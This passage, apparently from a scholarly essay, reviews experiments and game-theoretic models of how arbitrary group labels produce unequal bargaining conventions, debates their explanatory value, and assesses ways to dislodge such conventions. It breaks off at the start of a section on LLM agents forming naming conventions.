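The experiment had 112 participants, but the eight people in each session react to one another, so there are only 14 independent observations. In five of them, the majority made the low claim more often. Mohseni and colleagues put the statistical power at 0.58, which means an experiment of this size would fail to detect an effect as large as the one they observed 42 percent of the time. Small experiments that do reach significance also tend to overestimate the effect. The researchers call their result suggestive, and it needs a larger replication.

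The players did not know that there were groups, so they can't have been acting out of hostility towards outsiders or following a rule about how to treat a minority. This experiment shows how such a rule might start, while the Sydney experiment shows people using a visible label. Many majority members kept making the low claim when most of the minority did the same, although the high claim would have earned them more. They may have disliked taking the larger share or been avoiding risk.

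### Gender as a label

Gender, unlike a red card, has a meaning outside the laboratory. In *Gender Based Focal Points*, Holm (2000) had people play the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players earn something only if they choose the same outcome, but each prefers a different one. Players chose their own preferred outcome more often when their partner was a woman. This helped men and women coordinate, so mixed groups earned more on average than groups of one sex.

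Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, describe three versions of Holm's experiment. In the first, Swedish students learned their partner's gender from a questionnaire marked "female student" or "male student". The second used invented Swedish names and gave the same result. In the third, American women were more insistent towards women, but American men were not. Isoni and colleagues point out that two women who both insist earn nothing. The wish to coordinate can't explain that behaviour, so players may have been expressing attitudes they already had.

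Later studies have not consistently found the effect. *Gender and economic preferences in a large random sample* (Boschini, Dreber and colleagues, 2014) found no difference in a random sample of the Swedish population when people knew their partner's gender. *Gender Effects in the Battle of the Sexes* (Adriani, Pompeo and Sonderegger, 2021) was a preregistered study of almost 1,700 people in India and Norway. Each played once, online, with a partner from the same country. The player who got their preferred outcome earned 1,000 points, worth 60 Norwegian kroner or 220 Indian rupees, and the other earned 500.

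Indian women without a university degree insisted on their preferred outcome about 20 percentage points more often against a woman than against a man. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant for Indian men without a degree, and absent among Indian graduates. Norwegians as a whole did not respond to their partner's gender, but male graduates were more insistent when they knew they were facing a man.

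Adriani and colleagues also asked people to guess what their partner would choose. Taking these guesses into account hardly changed the results. They conclude that the Indian women gave way to men because they minded a man's larger share less, not because they expected men to insist. But a single guess is a rough measure of what someone expects. The differences also appeared only after the economists divided the players into eight groups by country, sex and education, so one or two could be due to chance.

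How a game is described can also affect how people play it. Görges (2021, *Of housewives and feminists*) had heterosexual couples in Germany play the battle of the sexes, and described the game to some of them as a choice about how to specialise within a family. According to Adriani and colleagues, women responded strongly to this reminder of gender roles, while men did not.

### Cues that favour one player

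Even a label that doesn't mark a group can determine who gets more. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that two people who can't communicate look for a focal point, an outcome that stands out to both. He thought a sensible person would accept the smaller share if the focal point gave it to them.

Isoni and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which one player, Row, preferred an outcome that gave Row 600 points and the other player 200. When both players chose at the same time, they reached this outcome in 19 percent of cases. When Row chose first, without the other player seeing the choice, they reached it in 62 percent. Moving first gave Row no information and changed no payoffs, so the advantage was as arbitrary as owning a territory in the simple hawk–dove model.

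Crawford and colleagues (2008) found a much weaker effect when the label belonged to an option instead of a player. They called two options X and Y. When both options paid each player 5 dollars, 76 percent of people chose X, so two random players would match 64 percent of the time. The label became almost useless when one player would get 5 dollars and the other 5.10. Only 52 percent then chose X, and the matching rate fell to 38 percent.

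Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, suspected that people would respond more to cues that connect players with the things they are dividing. They showed two players a grid with their bases on opposite sides and discs worth money in between. Each player secretly chose which discs to claim. If both claimed the same disc, both got nothing. In some games every disc was equally far from the two bases, and in others each player had discs near their own base.

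Players tended to claim the discs on their own side, and two players earned more together when the discs were laid out this way. This was true even when the nearest discs gave one player 6 pounds and the other 5, so position led to systematically unequal earnings. The cue worked less well in these unequal games than when both sides were worth 5 pounds. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng replicated these findings in 2020.

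In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2025), 100 people each played 24 games under a changed payoff rule. If both players claimed the same disc, it was worth nothing, but they kept their other discs, so claiming every disc could never reduce a player's own payoff. Yet the share of players who did so ranged from 35 to 63 percent across the games and exceeded half in only four. The economists think that many players asked what would be best for the pair and then did their part. But players favoured by the layout did not always take the larger share.

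Two related studies show that such cues can be fragile. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, found only small effects on coordination when players knew just their own payoffs. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, found that making labels more conspicuous helped in games similar to the battle of the sexes, but not when the outcomes also differed in how unequal or efficient they were.

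In all these games except those with equally valuable sides, the players could agree on using the whole resource only if someone got less. Mehta and colleagues (1992) used a game that allowed an equal split. Each player received four cards at random from a pack of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth 10 pounds, so if both players held aces, they had to agree on how to divide the money. Each stated how much they wanted, as in the demand game.

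| Aces held | Demanded £5 | Demanded a share in proportion to their aces |
|---|---|---|
| One | 48% | 33% (£2.50) |
| Two | 95% | 95% (£5) |
| Three | 52% | 12% (£7.50) |

The cards influenced people's demands, but about half of those with one or three aces still demanded 5 pounds. Another 24 percent of the players with three aces demanded 6 pounds, a compromise between half and three-quarters. Players with one ace were more willing to accept a quarter than players with three aces were to demand three-quarters.

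### Favouring one's own group

The psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues ran the best-known experiments on meaningless labels around 1970, with schoolboys in Bristol. They told the boys that they were grouped by how they had estimated numbers of dots, or by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but assigned them to groups at random. Each boy then divided points, worth small sums of money, between other boys whom he knew only by number and group. He could not give points to himself, and the boys did not bargain. Psychologists call this a minimal-group experiment because the members of a group share only a label.

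Most boys gave more to members of their own group. In some choices, a boy could give a member of his own group more points only by giving an outsider even more. For example, he might choose between giving 19 points to a member of his own group and 25 to an outsider, or giving them 7 and 1. Many boys leaned towards the second kind of division, which left their own group with less but put it ahead. Mohseni and colleagues did not tell their players about the groups because they knew such labels can provoke strong reactions.

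In-group favouritism of this kind differs from a discriminatory convention, in which the disadvantaged also follow the unequal rule and claim Low. If Klee boys favour Klee boys and Kandinsky boys favour Kandinsky boys, each group treats the other the same way, and equally large groups get about the same overall. If both groups favoured themselves in the demand game, both would claim High and neither would get anything.

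Recipients in Tajfel's experiments also can't refuse or make a counterclaim. A boy can therefore favour his group without the other group's cooperation and without having to guess what anyone else will do.

In the Sydney experiment, favouritism toward one's own colour can't explain why disadvantaged players played dove against favoured ones. Favoured players didn't treat their own colour well, since more than half of their late meetings with each other ended in a fight. Disadvantaged players did cooperate with each other, which looks like favouritism, but this cooperation coexisted with the convention that put them at a disadvantage.

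Favouritism can still help a convention form, as it did in the simulations with in-group preference. Finding that one group favours itself isn't enough to tell favouritism from a convention, so an experimenter has to let both groups make claims and record how each treats the other.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Players in Sydney finished both games in one session, and those in the Red King experiment usually took less than half an hour. No newcomers learned the rule from older members, and no children grew up expecting to give way, so such experiments can't show whether a colour convention would outlast the people who started it. The Sydney players also saw every group's average behaviour and earnings after each round, which probably made the convention form faster than if they had learned only from their own experience.

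Using real identities makes an experiment more like society but harder to interpret. A person who gives way to a man may be following a rule learned at home, expressing a preference or guessing what he will do. Assigning people colours at random rules out such a learned rule, but it also leaves out family ties, the law and the consequences of acting out of character in front of people one will meet again.

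Most people also bring a norm of fairness into the laboratory. Mohseni and colleagues removed the equal split from their game so that this norm would not hide the effect of group size. The basic hawk–dove game also has no stable equal division, so neither experiment tested whether random group labels can cause people to abandon such a division, as sometimes happens in the simulations of classes. The card game had a stable equal division, but its cue was not a purely arbitrary label, because a player with three aces could claim to have contributed more.

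## Do the models explain real social inequality?

The laboratory experiments suggest that an arbitrary label can lead people to divide resources unequally, but not that any existing inequality began this way. The models could support three claims: that a discriminatory convention could produce inequality, that it would do so even if nobody were prejudiced, and that it did so in a particular case, such as one country's pay gap.

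The easiest claim to defend is that the models show how inequality could arise. *Using math to understand inequity* (Oxford University Press, 2020) describes models of inequity as especially useful for highlighting "spaces of possibility". Philosophers call an explanation "how-possibly" if it describes a process that could have led to an outcome, without showing that it did. Such an explanation doesn't show how often the process occurs, but it can refute the argument that a lasting pay gap must reflect dislike or differences in ability, because identical agents without dislikes can end up with shares of 30 and 70.

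Watkins and Smead point out that O'Connor makes stronger claims too. She sometimes offers "how-potentially" explanations, which require that real populations plausibly met the model's conditions, and sometimes "how-minimally" explanations, which identify the minimal conditions needed to produce the outcome.

O'Connor (2017), in *Modeling Minimal Conditions for Inequity*, defends this last kind, arguing that a model can show that a few commonplace factors are enough to generate inequity, whether or not they caused it in the real world. A model without prejudice is useful partly because it differs from the real world, where prejudice is common. It can show whether social categories and ordinary learning could keep producing inequality if a society got rid of prejudice.

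"Enough" could mean that inequality sometimes follows from these factors or that it usually does. In a lecture, O'Connor (2025) called the emergence of unfairness a "robust, widespread result". Modellers have found it with several games and learning rules, so it is robust in that sense. But most of Bruner's simulations with groups of equal size ended in an equal split, and Poza and colleagues rarely got classes under the original rule.

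O'Connor comes closest to claiming that a convention caused real inequality when she argues that gender exists to divide labour and offers the cultural Red King effect as a plausible explanation of many actual disadvantages. Both claims need historical evidence.

### Conquest, law and violence

Hicks (2019), in *White Supremacy and Evolutionary Games*, argues that the Red King effect can't explain the origins of white supremacy in slave societies. Players in a demand game choose their claims, but enslaved Africans could not choose whether to work. Europeans abducted them, shipped them across the Atlantic and tortured them to make them work. Hicks had read O'Connor's paper with Bright and Bruner on intersectional disadvantage, but only the introduction to her book.

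Hicks considers repairing the model by treating the choice as one between complying and rebelling, and including the violence in the payoffs. But a rebellion's chances depend on how many people join and whether someone informs the slaveholders, so this would require a more complex game with many players.

He thinks the relative sizes of the groups are a more serious problem. White people were a minority in South Carolina from about 1708 to about 1910. In 1788, Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had about 25,000 Europeans, 22,000 free people of colour and 700,000 slaves. The Red King effect usually favours the larger group, but here a small minority took the wealth. Watkins and Smead make the same objection with the example of apartheid. They think power and historical precedent are more plausible explanations in most real cases.

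O'Connor has also modelled power, but Hicks replies that in the intersectional models, power adds to a majority's advantage instead of working against it. He suggests a model in which one group is larger but much weaker, and says that power would then explain the result despite the effect of group size.

This might take little power in the game with claims of 40 and 60. If the minority learns much faster than the majority and neither has a fallback, the minority gets the larger share from a third of the starting points. A fallback of 20 for the minority raises this to half, which cancels the effect of size, and a fallback of 30 raises it to two-thirds.

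The philosopher Ann Cudd, whose review of the book prompted Hicks's essay, answers that violence and greed reinforce O'Connor's explanations but don't nullify them. This is a good defence of the claim about possibility but a weaker one of the claim about a particular case, because conquest and law could have imposed the unequal division without any bargaining. A convention may still help explain why such a division lasts after the law has changed, which would fit Weisbuch's results.

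The sociologists Mario Small and Devah Pager have criticised economists for a similar omission. They argue that organisational rules and laws can lead to unequal treatment even if the people who follow them have no prejudice. Paula Onuchic's survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* describes a model by Pęski and Szentes in which an employer turns down a profitable partnership with a worker of another colour because he fears that members of his own group will punish him by refusing to work with him later. Onuchic cautions that models like this come closer to what the sociologists have in mind but don't fully describe it.

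### How much depends on the set-up?

Before O'Connor used the demand game to explain unfairness, Brian Skyrms used it in the 1990s to explain why people share equally. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998) replied in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice* that such explanations should meet three standards, which also apply to O'Connor's explanations. People must have faced situations like the game often enough, the result must hold under many starting conditions, and it must not depend on one particular process, such as genetic inheritance or imitation.

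D'Arms and colleagues discuss a version of the game in which a referee takes the whole cake if the players ask for too much. Real life has few such referees, but D'Arms and colleagues accept that the game could represent people whose food spoils while they argue, or who lose as much by fighting as the prize is worth. However, such people usually know each other and can choose whom to deal with, so modellers can't simply assume that they meet at random.

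The result depends on who meets whom. In Skyrms's model, people claim a third, a half or two-thirds. The population may settle on equal shares, or on a mixture in which half the people claim a third and half claim two-thirds. Everyone in the mixture averages a third. A newcomer who claims a half succeeds only half the time and averages a quarter, so fair claims can't spread.

Skyrms then let people meet others with the same strategy somewhat more often than chance would produce. If a share *p* of the population uses a strategy, the chance that one of its users meets another is

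*p* + *e*(1 − *p*)

where *e* is the strength of the tendency. People who claim two-thirds now run into each other more often, so some of them do better to become modest. The mixture balances again when those who remain meet a modest partner half the time. A newcomer who claims a half also meets a modest partner half the time, and meets another fair claimer with an additional probability of *e*. The newcomer therefore averages (½ + *e*)/2, which is more than a third when *e* is above one-sixth. This explains why the unequal mixture virtually disappeared in the simulations once *e* reached 0.2.

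D'Arms and colleagues asked why greedy people would seek each other out, since they get nothing when they meet. When only fair claimers find their own kind, with *e* again at 0.2, the newcomer averages 0.3, and the mixture survives. In their simulations, the number of starting points that led to the mixture grew by about 67 percent when greedy people also avoided each other, and by about a further 13 percent when being choosy about partners lowered a person's payoff.

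Their criticism partly helps O'Connor, because it weakens the case that evolution reliably leads to fairness. Tags also give the greedy players what they needed, a way to claim High only against people who will claim Low. But her results depend on similar modeling choices. Watkins and Smead argue that the Red King effect isn't a minimal explanation because, as O'Connor acknowledges, it requires particular payoffs and learning rules as well as groups of different sizes. To show that it is a plausible explanation, she would need evidence that real bargains have such payoffs.

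Several philosophers have defended this use of game theory. Alexander, who had worked with Skyrms on a model of bargaining between neighbours, proposed an account of evolutionary explanation that he thought avoided the criticisms by D'Arms and colleagues. *Robustness and Conceptual Analysis in Evolutionary Game Theory* also concludes that modellers can answer the charge that their games are too arbitrary and simple, but only if they first clarify how concepts such as fairness relate to the formal description of a game.

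### Existing groups and ideas of fairness

The basic models also take the groups as given, and O'Connor acknowledges that they don't fully explain how the categories arise. Watkins and Smead ran simulations with eye colour and height, and conclude that she has shown how people could come to assign roles by gender, but not the minimal conditions that would lead them to. Rival theories have the same gap, as Onuchic finds that economists say little about why a society singles out some identities and usually point to history.

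The agents also start without any sense of fairness, whereas many people in the laboratory ask for half. Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, reviews a long dispute about this omission. Critics such as D'Arms and Philip Kitcher say that morality includes guilt and attitudes towards wrongdoers as well as behaviour. D'Arms argued in *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?* (2000) that if people learned to claim half only because it benefited them, they would not need to feel guilty about claiming more. Alexander later doubted that such models could capture morality at all. Volkov answers that they can if we define morality in terms of emotions, and emotions by what they do, and offers a computational model as a proof of concept.

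These critics were discussing explanations of morality. O'Connor has an easier task, because she needs to explain what each group receives, not why people feel guilty. But feelings can also affect what people ask for. The models assume that a yellow prefers 30 to nothing, but a person who resents an unfair offer may prefer nothing and keep asking for 50. If enough people feel this way, the unequal convention may never form. On the other hand, favoured people who have come to believe they deserve 70 may defend it more stubbornly than the models' agents do.

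### What would tell the explanations of a wage gap apart?

When a woman earns less than an equally productive man, economists usually attribute the gap to dislike of women or to beliefs about women's ability.

Gary Becker proposed the taste-based explanation in 1957, when he modelled employers who disliked hiring Black workers. Applied to women, the explanation is that employers dislike hiring them and will do so only at a lower wage. Kenneth Arrow objected that employers without this dislike would make more profit and eventually take over the market. In later models, the wage gap can persist because finding a job takes time. A woman who knows that some employers will reject her accepts a lower wage from the others, so even unprejudiced employers can pay her less.

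Statistical discrimination begins with imperfect information. In Edmund Phelps's 1972 model, an employer estimates a worker's productivity by combining a test score *s* with the average *μ* of the worker's group:

estimate = *ws* + (1 − *w*)*μ*

The weight *w* is closer to 1 when the test is more accurate. Suppose a man and a woman both score 70, and men average 60 and women 50. If *w* is 0.5, the employer expects 65 from him and 60 from her. With a better test and a *w* of 0.8, the estimates are 68 and 66, so the gap shrinks from 5 to 2.

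An employer who wrongly believes that women average 50 will make the same calculation, which is discrimination based on inaccurate beliefs. If the averages are equal but the test is less accurate for women, employers pay very able women too little and less able women too much. If employers pay each worker exactly what they expect that worker to produce, women's average pay doesn't fall, so a less accurate test alone can't explain an average pay gap.

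The first three rows of the table follow from the models in Onuchic's survey, and the last from the demand game.

| Cause of the gap | With better evidence of each worker's productivity | After good evaluations by earlier employers |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike | Need not shrink | Need not shrink |
| Accurate beliefs about group averages | Shrinks | Shrinks but doesn't reverse |
| Inaccurate beliefs | Shrinks | Can reverse |
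| Discriminatory convention | Stays if pay is still bargained over | Stays unless she gets better outside offers |

Discrimination against women can reverse if an employer suspects that earlier evaluators underrated women, because the employer would infer that a woman they praised anyway was especially good. Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg tested this on an online platform where users rate one another's posts. They assigned posts to accounts that differed in gender and past ratings. Posts on women's accounts got worse ratings than posts on men's when the accounts had no history, but better ratings when the accounts had a series of positive evaluations. This reversal is consistent with inaccurate beliefs but doesn't prove them, because Roland Fryer has shown that a reversal can also occur with accurate beliefs if workers keep investing in their skills.

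Neither column of the table clearly separates dislike from a convention, but employers' hiring decisions might. An employer who dislikes women will avoid hiring them at equal wages, while one who gets 70 from bargains with women and 50 from bargains with men should want to hire women. Competition to hire women could then improve their outside offers and raise their pay, so such a convention can last only if something limits that competition.

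Arrow's idea that employers' beliefs can be self-fulfilling is closer to a convention. In Coate and Loury's version, employers expect few members of one group to acquire a skill, which makes training less worthwhile for that group's members, so few of them train. If that group and the employers moved to a better arrangement, the other group would lose nothing. But in the demand game, the favoured side loses 20 when its share falls from 70 to 50, so it has a reason to resist the change. The simplest models of self-fulfilling beliefs include no such reason, though later versions add one by making the two groups' wages depend on each other.

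### Is anyone to blame if nobody intended it?

An explanation of inequality that doesn't rely on prejudice can sound like an excuse for it. Onuchic reports a similar worry that a cynical reader might see statistical discrimination as efficient and not worth fighting. She cites András Tilcsik's argument that the theory itself can encourage people to see stereotyping as useful and acceptable. She replies that many of these models describe inefficient traps or failures to coordinate, so economists who explain discrimination this way aren't defending it. The demand game gives even less reason to defend inequality, because an equal split uses the same 100 as a split of 30 and 70, and the favoured agents have done nothing to earn more.

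It is harder to say what an individual should do. If one green asks for 50 instead of 70 while yellows still claim 30, no one gets the 20 she gives up. Her restraint helps yellows only if they expect it and ask for more. But real people can say in advance what they will ask for, or hand back part of what they receive. Their lack of prejudice may mean they act without malice, but it doesn't excuse them for knowingly taking the larger share when they could do otherwise.

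How an inequality arose also affects who owes what to whom. People who lost out through a series of accidents have a different complaint from people whose ancestors were enslaved, even if both groups now get 30. The models can show that a convention could have arisen without wrongdoing, but that isn't evidence that it actually arose that way.

O'Connor told the UCI School of Social Sciences that it is wrong to think in terms of "ultimately righting" inequity, because ordinary learning keeps pushing societies towards unfair conventions. She concludes that people will always have to struggle against inequity. On this view, people have a duty to correct an unfair convention even if no one meant to create it.

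## How can a discriminatory convention be dislodged?

If only chance can end a discriminatory convention, it may outlast any real society, so people who want to change it have to act on purpose. How many of them must act depends on what they start to claim. Take the game with claims of 30, 50 and 70, and suppose that greens claim High against yellows, who claim Low. If a share *m* of yellows begins to claim Medium, a green who claims High gets nothing from those yellows and 70 from the rest. Claiming Medium would earn her 50 from every yellow, which is better when

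70(1 − *m*) < 50, or *m* > 2/7

The table gives the critical mass for this change and two others. The critical mass is the share of one group that must change before the other group does better by following.

| Who changes | New claim | Critical mass | Other group's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellows | Medium | 2/7 (29%) | Medium |
| Yellows | High | 4/7 (57%) | Low |
| Greens | Medium | 3/5 (60%) | Medium |

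To dislodge the convention, yellows need twice as many people if they claim 70 as they do if they claim 50. A green can respond to a claim of 50 by claiming 50 herself, and she still gets 50 from yellows who claim 30. If yellows claim 70, she can reach a deal with them only by accepting 30, which reverses the convention instead of ending it.

The critical mass was 58 percent in the contract game that Hwang and colleagues studied, because a rich person who switches to the equal contract gets nothing from poor people who still follow the unequal one.

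All these figures are shares of one group. If yellows are a tenth of the population, 2/7 of them is less than 3 percent of everyone.

### What the first to change lose

A yellow who claims Medium against a green who claims High gets nothing, instead of the 30 she would get by claiming Low. Claiming Medium leaves her better off on average only after more than three-fifths of greens have switched from High to Medium. A green who switches first loses less, because she gets 50 instead of 70, but far more greens than yellows have to switch to dislodge the convention.

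Suppose that 40 percent of yellows hold out for 50, and that each green bases her claim on the last 20 yellows she met. She will switch when six of them have claimed Medium, which takes about 15 encounters. If the groups are equally large, a yellow who holds out loses about 450 over those 15 bargains. She then gains 20 per bargain, so she needs about 23 more bargains to break even. A yellow who kept claiming Low until then loses nothing and can claim the same 50 afterwards.

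### Can a quarter of the population change a convention?

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs looked at a picture of a face and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who kept using a different name.

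In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, an average of 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, between 72 and 100 percent of the other participants were using it. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent. In one pair of groups, the group that succeeded had just one more confederate than the group that failed.

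The new name is the better choice only if more than half of a person's partners use it, but a quarter can be enough to displace the old name because people judge from a small sample. Centola and colleagues estimated that participants relied on about their last 12 rounds. If 25 percent of partners use the new name, about 5 percent of people will have met it in at least half of those rounds, compared with about 2 percent when 21 percent use it. People who switch then make the new name more common in other people's samples.

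In the researchers' model, the threshold is 24.3 percent in large populations. But they fitted the model's memory length to the same participants' choices, so its agreement with the results is not an independent test. They also warn that the threshold is not always 25 percent. In their simulations, it rose with longer memories but stayed well below half.

*The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, found average tipping points of 24 percent in models and 27 percent in empirical studies, with a range from 10 to 43 percent. These averages come only from cases in which a minority became a majority, so they don't measure how often a minority of that size fails.

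In the naming experiment, everyone could earn as much under the new name as under the old one, whereas greens who go from 70 to 50 lose 20 in every bargain. Greens also lose less than yellows by holding out. When 40 percent of yellows claim Medium, a green who keeps claiming High averages 42 instead of the 50 she could get by claiming Medium, so she loses 8 per bargain, while each yellow who holds out loses 30. The greens in the models would switch anyway, because they consider only the next bargain. Real people might accept the smaller loss until the yellows give in.

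### Harmful norms that nobody wants

A group can get stuck with a convention even when it benefits no one. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied 1,020 students in 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. Random pairs repeatedly chose between two colours. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then people's payoffs changed one by one until everyone would earn more from the other colour. Partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the group had chosen the opposite colour to theirs, so the first to leave blue paid the most.

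If *b* is the gain from choosing one's preferred colour and *p* is the largest possible penalty, changing pays once the share of people who have changed exceeds

0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*

When the gain is 40 percent of the penalty, the threshold is 30 percent. The economists predicted that groups would nearly always change if the threshold was below 35 percent and rarely change if it was higher.

| Condition | Threshold | Groups that changed |
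|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from changing | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the earliest leaders | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The prediction was right for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions. *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the economists' later summary, reports that ten of the 12 groups with a poll or public information changed, one more than in the working paper.

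When players could set the penalty themselves, those who still preferred blue chose high penalties. Players who wanted to change then raised penalties too, to avoid the cost of a disorderly transition. Most of those who led a change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue.

The poll worked in a group where nearly everyone had come to want the same thing. A poll of greens and yellows might show that greens mean to keep their 70, which could discourage yellows from trying to change the convention.

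### Why persuading the willing can fail

Campaigners often begin with the people who are easiest to persuade. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020) explain in *The promise and the peril of using social influence* why this can waste effort. Their main example is female genital cutting, which many families continue partly so that their daughters can marry.

In a hypothetical group of ten families, two will stop cutting once 20 percent of families have stopped, two at 40 percent, two at 60 percent, two at 80 percent, and the last two only if someone persuades them directly. A campaign has the money to persuade two families. If it persuades the two most willing, 20 percent have stopped and nobody else follows, because the next two are waiting for 40 percent. If it persuades the two most resistant, the two most willing follow by themselves, which brings the total to 40 percent, and the rest follow in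 turn.

But resistant people are hard to persuade. In a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities, those most in favour of female genital cutting were the least likely to respond. When people also mix mainly with others who share their attitudes, Efferson and colleagues found that targeting a random sample generally works best, because it puts some converts in every social circle. In many of their simulations, the attitudes people already held mattered much more than whom the campaign targeted.

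The people who benefit from a discriminatory convention are likely to be the ones who resist changing it. Winning over greens who already dislike the rule may therefore produce few further changes, though they are easier to win over than the people who defend it.

### Hiding the label

If people can't see which group a partner belongs to, they can't choose their claims by group. Suppose the two groups are equally large, everyone splits evenly within their own group, and the tags suddenly disappear. Half of the claims a green remembers are Low and half are Medium, so she does best to claim Medium from everyone. The claims a yellow remembers are half High and half Medium, so at first she does best to claim Low, which earns 30 on average, compared with 25 for Medium. But greens have stopped claiming High, so she too learns to claim Medium.

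The evidence on how to dislodge a discriminatory convention comes mainly from simulations. Bruner found that an equal split became overwhelmingly likely once people misidentified their partner's group more than about 5 percent of the time. O'Connor told Nautilus that it may be hopeless to expect people to stop believing in social categories.

Hiding a label can fail if people guess it from a name or an accent, or if an employer reads applications without names but negotiates pay face to face. It can also backfire, because an organisation that doesn't record which group people belong to can't check whether one group is still getting less.

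### Better outside options

A fallback reduces what yellows lose by refusing. The last column of the table shows what happens if greens get the same fallback.

| Fallback | First yellow's loss from claiming Medium | Greens who must switch before her claim pays | Yellows who must claim Medium before greens switch, if greens have the same fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 60% | 29% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 33% |
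| 20 | 10 | 33% | 40% |
| 30 | 0 | Any | 50% |

A strike fund that pays only yellows reduces their losses from refusing a bargain, whereas a payment to everyone whose bargain fails also helps greens hold out. In laboratory experiments, better fallbacks raised people's demands less than theory predicts. LaCroix and O'Connor's simulations suggest that a few yellows with good fallbacks could improve the bargain for all yellows. But if only some disadvantaged people gain better fallbacks, the rest may do worse, as Black women did in the simulations of combined identities.

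### Refusing together

Coordinated refusal increases the number of people who break the rule at the same time. It matters most for large groups, whose members are unlikely to reach the critical mass if each decides alone. The best evidence for it here comes from the polls in the colour experiment, which changed only what people expected of one another. A pledge that takes effect only when a third of yellows have signed could work in the same way, and would spare the first signers from refusing alone.

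A refusal by slightly too few people achieves little. Centola says in Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* that a group at 24 percent sees hardly any effect, can't tell how close it is to succeeding, and may give up. Egalitarians repeatedly challenged unequal forms of address, such as the French "tu" for an inferior and "vous" for a superior, but these were the norm in many Indo-European languages for at least 500 years (Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, 2017, *The Evolution of Egalitarian Sociolinguistic Conventions*).

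People who enjoy defying convention might help dislodge a discriminatory one. In the model in *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences* (2024), people who always oppose the status quo help a population leave a bad choice. But they would also oppose an equal split once it became the status quo.

### Rules and quotas

O'Connor told Nautilus that explicit social rules are one of the best ways to deal with a particular case of inequity. A rule against claiming High, enforced by fines, reduces what greens earn from it. While yellows still claim Low, a green gains 20 by claiming High instead of Medium, so the expected fine must be more than 20 to deter this. If inspectors catch one offence in ten, the fine must be more than 200.

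The rule may not have to be permanent. Once more than three-fifths of greens comply, yellows do better to claim Medium. When they do, a green who returns to High gets nothing from them. If enforcement ends before yellows have learned to do this, greens can go back to 70.

A ban can also strengthen the practice it targets. Efferson and colleagues describe a 1956 ban on female genital cutting in the Meru district of Kenya, issued by a council of male leaders who were widely seen as pawns of the colonial power. Over the next three years, thousands of people defied the ban, and girls cut one another with razor blades, partly to assert their cultural identity. Greens who see their larger share as part of their identity might react similarly.

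A quota can set shares directly, for example by reserving half of all senior posts, or it can bring in more yellows. If people meet at random and yellows rise from 10 to 40 percent of a workplace, a green replaces her memories of yellows four times as fast, so she will notice sooner if they start to claim Medium. If they keep claiming Low, the quota only increases the number of unequal bargains.

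Centola and colleagues cite qualitative studies suggesting that conventions about gender in corporate leadership begin to tip when women make up about 30 percent of leaders, or perhaps nearer 40. That is close to the threshold in their own experiment, but all of their confederates were committed to change. In a company where 30 percent of managers are women, far fewer than 30 percent may be prepared to refuse unfair terms.

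### Changing who meets whom

Yellows who are willing to refuse have more effect if they work in the same places. Suppose they are 10 percent of all yellows, below the 2/7 threshold. If they all work in firms that employ a quarter of all yellows, they make up 40 percent of the yellows there, and greens in those firms do better to switch. Efferson and colleagues found that small campaigns also benefited when like-minded people mostly met one another. This clustering helped the new behaviour get established, but strong clustering kept it from spreading further.

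Yellows who avoid greens altogether escape unfair bargains but leave the rule in place for anyone who still has to deal with greens. Bringing the groups together by rewarding mixed research teams can instead increase the number of unfair collaborations.

### Why might the correction have to continue?

O'Connor holds that inequity needs continual correction, partly because past winnings can strengthen a group's position in the next bargain. Greens can also deliberately try to overturn an equal rule, since yellows do better to give way once more than 40 percent of greens return to claiming High. With 20 greens and 100 yellows, nine greens are enough to bring back the unequal rule, whereas it takes 29 yellows to end it. Each of the nine gives up 50 per bargain until yellows give way, so they would need to be well organised or rich enough to wait.

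Axtell and colleagues found that random departures upset an equal split less easily than an unequal one, which counts against the idea that every equal convention is always under pressure. O'Connor's view is more convincing for new kinds of bargains, such as those in a new profession or over a new source of income. These have no settled rule, so people may bring to them the claims they learned to make elsewhere.

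## Do groups of AI agents come to favour their own label?

AI agents often have no settled rule for dealing with one another, so conventions may form among them as they do among people. Most experiments on this question use LLM agents, which are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Researchers prompt each agent to act and give it a record of its earlier interactions.

### Can language models form a convention?

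In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) used the naming game that Centola and colleagues had run with people. Each group had 24 copies of one model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the results of its own last five interactions, but the prompt did not mention a wider group. With three of the four models, the whole group agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds.

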